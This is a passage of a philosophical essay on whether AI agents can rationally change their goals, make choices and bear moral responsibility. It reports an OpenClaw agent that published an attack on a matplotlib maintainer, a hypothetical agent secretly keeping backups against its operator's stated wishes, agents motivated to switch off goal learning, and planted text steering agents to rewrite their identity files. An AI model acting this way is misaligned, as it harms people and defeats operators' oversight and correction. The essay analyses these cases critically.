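The computer scientist Dennis replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) by looking at how programs represent goals. Both sides had mostly treated a goal as a utility function, a quantity to maximise. In other branches of AI, a goal describes a state of the world that the program either has or hasn't brought about. A program with this kind of goal makes enough paperclips and then turns to something else. It need not have a final goal. It also lacks full autonomy in Totschnig's sense, because researchers have no agreed method by which it could add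 new goals to the ones it selects from.

Dennis rejects the claim that a rational agent will never choose an action that changes its goal. Real programs have limited time and memory, so they may settle for the first action that is good enough. Suppose the paperclip agent accepts any action it expects to yield at least 90 paperclips. If it would still make 92 after coming to value stamps as well, it might adopt the new goal just because it considered that option first. A cautious program might likewise prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected score. Even a strict maximiser is bound to have an imperfect model of the world, so it may alter its own goal through an action it expected to be harmless.

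These points weaken the prediction that advanced machines will keep their goals, and that prediction is what matters most to anyone relying on a machine to stay friendly. They do less to show that an agent can have a *reason* to change its goal. An agent that changes its goal because of a bad forecast does so by accident. The agent that settles for 92 paperclips comes closer to a rational change because it acts within its own standards, but those standards gave it no reason to prefer the new goal to the old one.

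Dennis then asks how a program could represent the values Totschnig appeals to. They might be a higher utility function. A program whose top function measured the good of humanity could make paperclips until there were enough, then switch to something more useful. They might be written rules, as in a proposed "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if that choice breaks the laws of war. Or a program might learn two functions from examples, one for its task and one for ethical limits, and have a way to decide between them. So far, programmers have used such values mainly to restrict how a program pursues its goals, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead a program to adopt new goals.

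She also doubts that a fixed utility function rules out full autonomy. By Totschnig's definition, the program that serves humanity is not fully autonomous, because it never chose its top function. But this matters less the more abstract that function is. "Serve humanity" settles very little by itself, so a program that worked out what serving humanity required would make most of the decisions Totschnig wanted an autonomous agent to make.

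### Reasoning about ends

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson holds that people reason about vague ends by specifying them, and that they judge a specification by how well it fits with everything else they care about. For example, a man who retires may want to give something back to his town. He can't look for the means until he decides what giving something back would be, which might be coaching the football team or standing for the council. If standing for the council would end an old friendship, he may look for another way to help the town, or he may reconsider the friendship.

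Elijah Millgram, in *Practical Induction* (1997), adds that people learn from experience what is worth pursuing. If the man coaches for a season and finds it boring, he has learned something about his ends that he could not have worked out by reflection alone.

Petersen applies this approach to AI. If nobody can write out a complex goal in full, a machine will have to learn it, which will involve reasoning about its own goals. He also argues that a superintelligent machine would see no sharp line between its own goals and other agents', so this reasoning might be ethical. That last step looks optimistic, because a chess player can work out her opponent's goals in detail and still want only to beat him.

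The retired man can reconsider the friendship because he has other ends to judge it by, as Watson said of people's values. The paperclip agent has only one end, so it has no others to reconcile it with. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the man also has a single, complicated final goal that combines the town, the friendship and everything else according to their importance to him. But this is accurate only if their importance was settled before he started to think. He had never compared the council with his friendship, and his reasoning did not uncover a comparison that was already there.

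Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) dispute the orthogonality thesis more directly. They argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligent machines relies on two senses of "intelligence". The first step is that machines will surpass human *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal makes sense. The second step, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only if intelligence is just skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A machine with general intelligence should be able to see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless, and the first step doesn't apply to a machine with only the narrower skill.

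They are right that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts, but the case for concern may not need the wider sense. A machine that was good enough at finding means could be dangerous without ever asking whether its goal made sense. Being able to ask that question also doesn't guarantee acting on the answer. Many smokers think they should quit but keep smoking. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal *can* exist. This is compatible with other agents examining their goals and dropping them, and it doesn't establish which kind developers are likely to build.

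### Four changes that look alike

People on both sides use the phrase "changing its goal" to mean quite different things an agent might do. The server agent could have been doing any of four things when it edited its file.

An agent that appears to have changed its final goal may have changed only its means. If an agent stops deleting old backups to save money and compresses them instead, it still aims to save money. Everyone in the dispute agrees that rational agents routinely change their means.

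It may have updated its estimate of a goal that stayed fixed. Suppose its goal is to do whatever the operator would want, and it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she cares most about cost and a 30 per cent chance that she cares most about data. Cancelling the deletion is worth 10 if she puts data first and −5 if she puts cost first, while letting it run is worth nothing. At these odds, cancelling has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the agent lets the deletion run. It then learns that she has just paid for a second backup system. It judges that she would do this with a probability of 80 per cent if she puts data first, and 20 per cent if she puts cost first. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she puts data first is now

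(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

and cancelling is worth about 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 5, or roughly 4.5. The agent cancels the deletion and moves "protect customers' data" to the top of its file. Anyone reading the file would think that its priorities had been reversed, but it wanted the same thing throughout.

Whether an agent will want to keep this kind of learning switched on depends on how designers build it. Everitt and colleagues point out that if each lesson changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to switch the learning off, because every lesson is a loss by its present function. An agent estimating a fixed goal has no such motive, since better information helps it achieve that goal.

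The server agent may also have made a vague goal precise. "Protect customers' data" could mean keeping every record safe or treating the records as the customers wish, which would include erasing them on request. If the operator had one of these meanings in mind when she wrote the goal, an agent trying to carry out her meaning must again estimate what it was. If she had never thought about it, the goal doesn't settle the matter and the agent has to decide. Richardson describes this kind of change, and much of what Totschnig says about the meaning of goals concerns it.

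Finally, the agent may have replaced its goal. It would then act against the old goal even when it had estimated that goal correctly and specified it in any reasonable way. For example, an agent that used to care only about the operator's wishes would have replaced its goal if it secretly kept the backups after she explained that she understood the risk and wanted the lowest bill.

The finality argument applies only to replacement. An agent that changed its goal in one of the other three ways could be doing what that goal required. Replacement can also be rational when the old goal recommends it, as in Bostrom's exceptions, or when the agent has other final goals by which to judge the one it gives up. I don't see what reason an agent with a single, precise goal could have for replacing it, unless it also cared whether its goals were justified. In that case, it would have had more than one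 goal from the start.

### Files that agents may rewrite

Some agents can already edit their own instructions. OpenClaw, a popular program for running a language model as a standing assistant, keeps much of what defines an agent in plain text files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it adds these files to the model's input on every turn. AGENTS.md contains rules and priorities, and SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and limits. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with an invitation for the agent to edit the file: "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

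Most edits an agent makes to its own SOUL.md file probably change its means rather than its final goals. OpenClaw advises users to keep the file for voice, stance and style, and an agent that makes its own tone blunter may just have found that its user prefers short answers. OpenClaw also supplies a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file, in which case the agent chooses the wording of a change the user wanted.

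A more troubling case came to light in February 2026, after Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun and the agent published an article attacking him. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward, denied ordering or reading the article, and released the agent's SOUL.md file. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, but the file also contained the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when those lines had appeared or changed.

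Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction. He thinks it likely that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent edited or added to it, but nobody has established who wrote which lines. The free-speech passage misspells "amendment", which suggests that a human wrote it.

Suppose the agent did write both lines. "Don't stand down" could be a new means to an existing goal, if the agent had concluded that persistence gets more fixes accepted. It could also be a more precise version of an instruction to have opinions. "Champion Free Speech" looks more like a new final goal, since defending the First Amendment doesn't improve scientific software. Even so, the agent would have added a goal rather than replaced one, because its job was still to fix bugs.

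Shambaugh also describes how the file might have drifted through many small edits that depended on its first version and on what the agent came across online. Each run would have read the file, taken it as a description of itself and altered it slightly. The final version might be one that the first run would have rejected and that no run chose. The agent would resemble Everitt's ignorant agent, which modifies itself without predicting how it will behave afterwards. Its goals might really have changed, but not through any reasoning about whether they should.

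Researchers already take precautions against such drift. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents, none of which was allowed to edit its own SOUL.md. The paper cites Shambaugh as having documented personality drift, which is more than he claims. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes another danger: an outsider could plant text where an agent will read it, to steer the agent into rewriting its file. The edit would then serve the outsider's goal, even though the agent wrote it.

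*Autoreflection* concludes that agents whose identity lies in editable files can't have internal states in any classical sense. That goes too far, because a file affects the agent's behavior only when a model reads it, and the model's weights and activations are internal to the system. The weights and activations also limit what editing the file can achieve. A line in SOUL.md changes an agent's final goal only if the model comes to pursue the goal it describes for its own sake, and not just because it was trained to follow instructions.

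OpenClaw recommends that users who want a stable personality keep old versions of the file. With a dated history and a log of each run, Rathbun's operator could have learned who wrote "Champion Free Speech". To tell which kind of change it was, someone would have had to watch what the agent did when championing free speech conflicted with fixing bugs.

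## What makes an output a choice?

The operator could learn from a dated history of the server agent's file which run had moved "protect customers' data" to the top and what that run had written just before. She might still doubt that the agent had chosen anything, because the command to cancel the deletion came from a calculation followed by a random draw, and neither looks much like a person making a decision.

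### The draw

A language model's calculation ends with a score for every token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the server agent has finished comparing the storage cost with the loss of the records, and that only two tokens are in contention: "cancel", with a score of 2, and "proceed", with a score of 1. (The 80 and 20 per cent assumed earlier correspond to a gap of about 1.4 between the scores, but a gap of 1 is easier to work with.) The software divides each score by the temperature, T, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and gives each token its share of the total:

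P(cancel) = e^(2/T) ÷ (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the probability of "cancel" is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. At 0.5, the scores become 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. At 2, it falls to 0.62. Always taking the top-scoring token makes "cancel" certain. Another common method draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. At a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.7, that set contains only "cancel", which is again certain, but at a threshold of 0.9 "proceed" can also be drawn.

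The draw is usually pseudo-random, as a comment in the forum discussion *AI doesn't have free will, not sure about humans* points out. A formula generates the numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the formula produces 0.80, the deletion goes ahead at a temperature of 1, because the software picks "cancel" only for numbers below 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.88, so the same number leads the software to pick "cancel" and the records are saved. Rerunning the night with the same text, weights, settings and seed would give the same result.

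None of these settings changes the scores or the reasoning that led to them. It is hard to believe that an operator could remove an agent's ability to choose by making the software take the top token, and restore it a minute later, but that would follow if choosing required a random draw. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) recalls that Arthur Eddington and A. H. Compton looked for human free will in the randomness of quantum mechanics and later backtracked. He says that when people can't make a decision themselves, they let a coin toss make it.

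The temperature affects how reliably the agent's act follows from its assessment. At a very high temperature, "cancel" and "proceed" become almost equally likely, however good the case for cancelling. But one unlucky token need not decide what the agent does. Suppose it draws "proceed", reads this, and adds that these are the only copies and the job must stop. It hasn't chosen to proceed, just as a person who says "left" while turning right, and corrects herself, hasn't chosen to go left. If the agent corrects itself nine times in ten, the records will be lost in about 2.7 per cent of replays instead of 27.

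Chance also has an effect earlier, while the agent is writing its comparison. In one replay it may mention the missing second copy in its first line, and in another it may dwell on the storage bill. People don't pick the order in which considerations occur to them either, and we don't usually think this stops them from choosing. How the agent uses a consideration once it has come up matters more.

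### Choice as the best explanation

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, none of which refers to random sampling. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Normally, an adult who signs a contract with a clear head meets all three conditions and a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase does not.

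List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behavior. He adapts this method from Dennett's generous test for beliefs and desires. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means passing the test. List instead treats a successful explanation as evidence of something that exists independently of the explanation, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things fall.

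When a political scientist explains why a woman voted for the Greens, he assumes that she could have voted for any of several parties, that she compared them in light of what she wanted, and that she picked one on that basis. The explanation makes no sense if only one vote was open to her. List thinks any explanation that treats a machine as pursuing goals depends on the same assumptions.

He holds that a committee member's intention to vote yes causally controls the raising of her hand if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it with that intention in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is a poor explanation of the movement, because many slightly different states would also have raised her hand.

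List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. If we describe the exact state of a program that always takes the top-scoring token, it has no alternatives, because that state settles what it does next. But suppose we describe the server agent only as having found records with no other copy, knowing what storage cost, and caring about both. Thousands of exact texts fit this description, differing in details such as whether the cost comes before the records or in what order the customers appear. Some of these texts might lead the program to cancel the job and others to let it run. Both outcomes are therefore possible given the agent's beliefs and aims as described, and List holds that agents choose at this level.

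A roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes if we know only that it is spinning fast, although its exact motion settles where the ball lands. List can reply that the wheel is not an agent, so it doesn't help to explain its behaviour as a choice. A critic who thinks free will requires an open future can object more seriously that the agent was in one exact state when it acted, and only one outcome could follow from that state. On this view, the other outcomes seem possible only because the description leaves out details. List's defence is that the same would be true of a human brain in a deterministic world, and that a judge who asks whether the accused could have acted otherwise isn't asking about the exact state of his molecules.

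The defence won't persuade anyone who thinks determinism would rule out human freedom too. But it means that a critic who grants free will to a deterministic brain can't deny it to the server agent merely because its software is deterministic.

List also denies that a free choice has to be hard to predict. His friends know that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because he dislikes it, yet he could order wine. Similarly, an agent that cancels every job that would destroy the only copy of a record may be choosing each time. On his account, the lower temperature looks better, because the agent's intention to save the records has more control if a stray token defeats it one night in eight than if this happens one night in four.

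We can describe a chess program as considering the legal moves and choosing the one with the best score, or as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning goals or options. List says we should credit a system with free will only when an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it, and for a chess program or a thermostat it isn't. He adds that we may be justified in crediting an AI system with free will if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible.

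This last step needs care, because whether a mechanical explanation is feasible depends on who is doing the explaining. If researchers one day found a short mechanical account of everything the server agent does, it would be strange if their discovery took away its free will. List can say that the agent never had any, since the earlier explanation was only evidence, but then every verdict about a complicated machine is provisional. It is also not enough that the mechanical explanation is hard. Nobody can calculate next month's weather, but that doesn't lead anyone to think the weather has aims. The explanation in terms of aims has to be good in its own right, for example by predicting that the server agent will let a deletion run once a second copy exists.

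On List's account, free will belongs to the whole system that the computer and its software implement, just as a person's free will belongs to the person and not to their brain. This suggests that if the server agent made a choice, the whole system made it. The random draw, the scores and the lines of comparison would then be parts of how the agent chose, and no single one of them would be the choice.

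### Voyager and the drone

List sets out criteria but doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them. The philosopher Frank Martela goes further in a 2025 article that uses the same three conditions. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he examined two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an invented assassin drone. Systems like these set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust the plans when something goes wrong. Martela concludes that the only workable way to explain either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

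He says they have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will", in which an agent's intentions would alter the physical chain of causes. He does not claim that they have the physical kind, or that they are conscious. List objects to the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second best. In List's view, free will was never a physical property, so people don't have the physical kind either.

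Martela's confidence seems premature. A fictional drone does whatever its inventor says, so it can illustrate the conditions but can't show that a real machine meets them. Voyager is better evidence, but "only workable" is a strong claim about a program whose instructions and written plans we can read. If Voyager digs for iron because its last plan was "dig for iron", we can explain the digging by citing the plan. To decide whether we also need to say that Voyager *wanted* iron, we would have to know how it would behave if the plan failed or if it got iron some other way.

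### Does a chatbot want anything?

Everything so far depends on List's first condition, that the system has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide this condition into two parts. A believer needs internal states that represent the world, and it needs steady dispositions to act on them.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second program to read the model's activations and guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Memory alone can't explain how the model played. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and when researchers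 left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model did equally well at those games.

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal states changed its output. List requires this kind of dependence for causal control, but the experiments do not show that desires control the output, because a state that represents the world can guide output without being a desire.

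Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether artificial agents have desires. The best case for desires comes from coding agents, which divide a job into parts, list steps, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work, but the user supplied that goal. Many agents also begin each session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. Because training and instructions can pull an agent in different directions, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that its apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies.

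That a goal came from outside is a weak reason to deny that the agent has it. A gardener who plants roses because her employer asked for them still wants the roses to grow, at least while she is at work. The server agent's file also gives it something that outlasts a single session. The patchwork is more worrying, and it leads to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. If rewording a request makes a model act quite differently, we can't easily explain its actions as different ways of pursuing one goal.

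They suggest two responses to this. One is to count each session as a separate agent, so a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another session is writing. The other is to look for a deeper goal that stays the same, such as pleasing the user, which would produce different behaviour for different users. But if each session is its own agent, the session that answers the operator in the morning has to explain another agent's choice. And if the lasting goal is to please, the agent may have saved the records only because it thought the operator would like that, and its talk of protecting customers would misstate its aim.

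The first reply seems good enough for choice itself. A man who wakes with no memory of yesterday can still choose his breakfast. He needs aims that last long enough to govern the choice, and an agent can have such aims within a half-hour run. An experimenter can check whether the aims in a given run are steady by rewording the warning about the backups in ways that make no difference to the records and seeing whether the agent still cancels the job.

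### Taking an act as one's own

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, rejects this whole approach. His argument starts from moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the kind of agency in which an act expresses a stance that the agent can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality, which means states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own.
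3. Such agency is the form of free will that matters to responsibility.
4. Language models built on the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use, have neither the intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attribution.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the premise about commitment by comparing a man who deceives someone with a man who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, and others can ask him to justify it. The seizure expresses no such commitment. To explain intrinsic intentionality, he contrasts a woman who sees a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. If the room is actually 15°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people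 who use it.

Keshet argues that a language model is more like the thermometer. It is trained to match statistical patterns in text, and it connects symbols only with other symbols. Drawing tokens at random varies the output without making anyone its author, because nothing in the system weighs the alternatives or commits itself to one of them. He thinks the same is true of models that reason in writing, because they produce each step of the reasoning in the same way.

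The point about randomness is right, and List would accept it. But the conclusion about choice doesn't follow, because the premises concern responsibility. An ape that reaches for the fig instead of the leaf seems to choose, though nobody could ask it to answer for the decision. List thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense but mostly lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. To show that sampling is not choosing, Keshet would have to argue that every choice involves the commitment he describes.

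Keshet answers four objections. He replies to Dennett that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs is a way of predicting it and doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. This reply has some force against Dennett's definition but less against List, who uses the success of such predictions only as evidence. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system meaning or ownership. But functionalists also care about the causes inside a system, and the Othello experiment was about what happens inside.

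The third objection comes from philosophers who think that free will requires only responsiveness to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but denies that models meet it, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But a process that is statistical at one level can still respond to reasons at another. If the server agent cancels the job when the records have no other copy and lets it run when they do, it is responding to a fact that counts as a reason. Keshet can insist that the agent doesn't recognise the fact *as* a reason, but he then needs to explain how it would act differently if it did.

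Finally, Keshet considers models' fluent moral arguments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in the next, and Keshet thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two. If he is right, that would be good evidence that the model lacks commitment. One could test this by showing the model both passages, asking which it stands by, and checking whether its later conduct fits the answer. Many people are also inconsistent in what they say about promises.

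Two of Keshet's claims about how models work also need correcting. He writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage but not of post-training, where developers commonly score the model's own replies, so the model's output affects what it later becomes. His claim that models deal only in symbols fits a chatbot better than an agent with tools. When the server agent checks the schedule and finds the job gone, the text it reads depends on the state of a real machine. That may not give the words meaning *for the agent*, but Keshet offers no test of what would.

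His claim about self-attribution is easier to assess. He says that each output comes from a computation without self-reference or ownership, and that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what they produce. The experiments with inserted text are evidence against a complete absence of self-reference, since a model's judgment of whether it meant a word can depend on its own earlier state, which involves self-reference of some kind. But experimenters could easily fool the models, so this ownership is weak. Keshet's premise also requires more than telling one's own words from another's. A person who breaks a promise can see that he has failed at something he undertook, and may try to make up for it. To meet that standard, the server agent would have to treat a lost record as its own failure and act accordingly, and no experiment described so far has tested for anything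 like this.

### Betting on oneself

List and Keshet both look at the agent from outside. From the inside, it seems odd to predict a choice while still making it. While the woman at the draughts board is deciding whether to lose to her nephew, it would be strange for her to reason that she has let him win four times out of five, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she'll do it again. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both argued that someone who is deliberating should not assign probabilities to her own options at all.

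Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on betting. Suppose that the server agent prefers cancelling the job to letting it run, and someone offers it a ticket that pays £10 if it cancels. It should be willing to pay any price up to £10, since it can cancel the job and collect the money. On a standard view, the highest price that someone would pay for a bet, divided by the prize, shows how probable she thinks the outcome is. Here that is 10 ÷ 10, or 1, so the agent must be certain that it will cancel.

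But an agent that is certain it will cancel no longer regards letting the job run as a serious possibility. Only one option is left, so there is nothing to deliberate about. If this happened in every decision, there would never be a use for principles of rational choice, which are supposed to pick out the better options from a longer list. Levi concludes that we should give up the probabilities. He agrees with Spohn that they would be useless to an agent, which has to compare the options on their merits, though he doesn't think that having them would make it contradict itself.

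Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). One of his objections is that a person may doubt that he will do something even if he bets that he will. A smoker, for example, might refuse to stake £9.99 on getting through the evening without a cigarette. Levi answers that the smoker then isn't choosing whether to abstain, because he can't settle the matter now and so is in the same position as a friend who bets on him.

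That reply works for the smoker, but the argument has another weak point. The price an agent would pay for the ticket seems to depend as much on the agent's control over the outcome as on how likely the agent thinks the outcome is. A jockey who could decide who won a race would pay nearly £10 for a ticket on any horse, even if he hadn't yet decided which would win. Levi says that his conclusion depends on equating betting prices with probabilities, so a critic can keep the probabilities but deny that they equal betting prices.

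Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), he replies to arguments for it that appeal to agency, betting, decision theory and the worry that principles of choice would have no use. He also proposes several uses for the probabilities that Levi calls useless. In the philosopher Katia Vavova's summary, he argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream decision theory and has absurd consequences. Ordinary life seems to support him, since a guest who hasn't decided whether to go to a party can sensibly tell the host that she'll probably come.

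A deliberator shouldn't do something *because* she'll probably do it. This point may explain much of the disagreement over whether people can have beliefs about what they are about to choose. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that the dispute is often about words. James Joyce, for example, says people can have such beliefs, but he also holds that a deliberator may disregard evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this amounts to the view he claims to reject.

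The distinction matters for language models because they are first trained to predict text. At the point where the server agent decides, the network in effect gives "cancel" a probability of 0.73. An engineer can treat this number as a forecast, but the agent needn't, because its comparison of costs and records doesn't use the number. A model might instead decide by working out what an assistant in its position would typically do. Its action would then rest on a prediction, like the one the woman's sister could make about her.

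An experimenter could test for this by adding a line to the server agent's text saying that earlier runs had let nine out of ten such jobs go ahead. If the line made the agent let the job run, the agent might be doing what it expected itself to do. It might also have inferred that the operator approved of those runs, so the experimenter should add that the runs were faulty and that the operator was unhappy with them. An agent deciding on the merits should then ignore the statistic.

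Velleman has a different explanation of why evidence seems not to bind a person who is deciding. His paper "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) builds on his idea that an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Suppose that a man has ordered soup in the same café every day for a year. He can still tell the waiter "I'll have the fish" without being wrong, because saying it will make it true. The same would hold if he said he'd have the soup, so he is free to assert either of two incompatible things about his future. Another customer trying to predict his order has to go by the evidence.

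Velleman thinks people confuse this with a different kind of freedom. Because nothing stops us from truly saying that we'll do one thing or the other, we suppose that nothing has yet determined which we'll do. But causes the man knew nothing about may have settled his order that morning, and he would still have been entitled to say "fish", because he didn't need to consult them to be right.

A language model could have this freedom only if what it said determined what it did. Suppose the server agent writes "I'll cancel the 3:00 deletion". If that line causes its next command, and the command would have been different had the agent written "I'll let it run", the statement works like the man's order. In the forecasting experiments, the models' statements mostly did not determine what they did, so the models were in the position of the regular at the next table.

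### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd argues mathematically that deciders can't always know their decisions in advance. A decider, in his sense, is anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision. His proof adapts Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no program can determine, for every given program and input, whether the given program will ever finish.

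No predictor can be right about every decider. Suppose a predictor takes a description of any decider and a yes-or-no question, and predicts the decider's answer. An engineer could then build a contrary decider that runs the predictor on its own description and gives the opposite answer. If the predictor outputs "yes", the contrary decider answers "no", and the prediction is false.

Real deciders have deadlines. The server agent has until three o'clock to act, and if it hasn't acted by then the deletion runs, so its silence counts as a "no". An observer could therefore always learn its answer by running a copy until the deadline. But Lloyd shows that any general method of predicting deciders with deadlines must sometimes take longer than they take to decide. He infers that people feel free because they can't know what they'll decide until they have gone through the process of deciding, and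 that they would feel this way even in a deterministic world.

The words "general" and "sometimes" limit what Lloyd has proved. The theorem rules out a method that is quick and right for every decider, but it allows a quick method that works for one decider nearly all the time. Lloyd gives the example of his wife, who had a quick way to predict his order at a restaurant in Santa Fe. For years he studied the menu, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as she had known he would.

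*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the halting problem. It claims that artificial agents can never predict the outcome of their algorithms without running them, and treats this as a basic limit on what computers can do in ethics. This overstates the theorem, since programmers can predict what many particular programs will do. If, as Lloyd assumes, a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the limit would also apply to people and so couldn't distinguish them from machines.

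*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that nobody could always predict a free agent, even with full information about it and even if it used no random procedure. The contrary decider, for example, can defeat predictions that it learns of before it acts. But a machine that just reverses whatever it reads doesn't seem free, so defeating predictions in this way is poor evidence of freedom.

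Lloyd proposes a test of four questions that a decider asks itself: whether it is a decider, whether it decides by a process that a computer could in principle simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions beforehand. If it answers yes to the first three and no to the last, it is likely to *believe* that it has free will. If it answers yes to all four, Lloyd says it is lying. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system could pass, because it has to allocate memory and time to itself as well as to other programs, and can't predict how it will allocate them until it has run its own procedures.

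Lloyd offers the test as one of belief in one's own free will, not of free will itself, and says that passing it doesn't require consciousness. The test relies on honest answers, since a trivial machine wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would pass without considering anything. Much the same problem arises with a language model, which could have learned the right answers from human writing.

An investigator could do better by checking the model's answer to the last question against its behaviour. But a model might fail to predict its decisions for reasons unrelated to deliberation. Its decisions may depend on a random draw, or it may have too little information about its own tendencies, as the forecasting experiments suggest. Even the kind of failure Lloyd has in mind, where the only way to get the answer is to work it out, wouldn't be enough to show that the model makes a choice. A program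 searching for a very large prime number can't report the number before finding it, but we wouldn't say it chooses the number.

We can still learn from comparing an agent's forecasts with its decisions. Suppose a technician sets the software to always take the top-scoring token, which removes chance. She gives the server agent a hundred different batches of backups. For each batch, she first asks for a one-word forecast of what the agent will do, using a separate copy of the run, and then lets the agent write out its comparison and act. If the forecasts nearly always match the commands, the written comparison probably added little to a decision that was already settled. If they often differ, and the commands fit the facts about the records better than the forecasts did, the agent was finding out what it would do by working out what to do.

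## Would knowledge and choice make an artificial agent morally responsible?

Suppose the server agent passes every test so far. It knows that it is cancelling the deletion, and has whatever sense of "I" that knowledge requires. It has assessed its priorities, and it makes choices. The customer who asked the company to erase her data learns that her records are still there. Could she fittingly blame the agent, as she could blame a technician who had done the same?

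Many philosophers would say that knowledge and choice aren't enough to make an artificial agent morally responsible. Some object that the agent's values came from its designers, others that it feels nothing, and others that it can't understand or respond to moral criticism.

### A mechanism of one's own

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible only for actions over which they have "guidance control". On their account, a person has this control only if the process leading to the action, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

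They set a moderate standard for responding to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. For example, if the server agent would recognise a saving of £1,000 as enough reason to let the deletion run, it should also recognise a saving of £2,000 as enough. But the mechanism doesn't have to act on every good reason it recognises, as long as there is some possible situation in which it would act differently because there was good reason to.

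A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She comes to see that her choices affect the world and accepts that others can fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also base this view of herself on evidence, such as her parents scolding her for kicking a ball at the greenhouse and thanking her for laying the table.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can meet these conditions, because ownership requires self-reflection and a place in a moral community. But an agent could learn from its logs that its commands determine which records customers lose. It is less clear what would count as the agent accepting that blame is fair. Developers could train a model to write "I take full responsibility", but the model would then hold this view of itself because of training rather than evidence.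 Adults also tell children that they are responsible long before the children can check, so the difference may be one of degree.

### Beth's new values

Philosophers often test ideas about ownership with stories of manipulation. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

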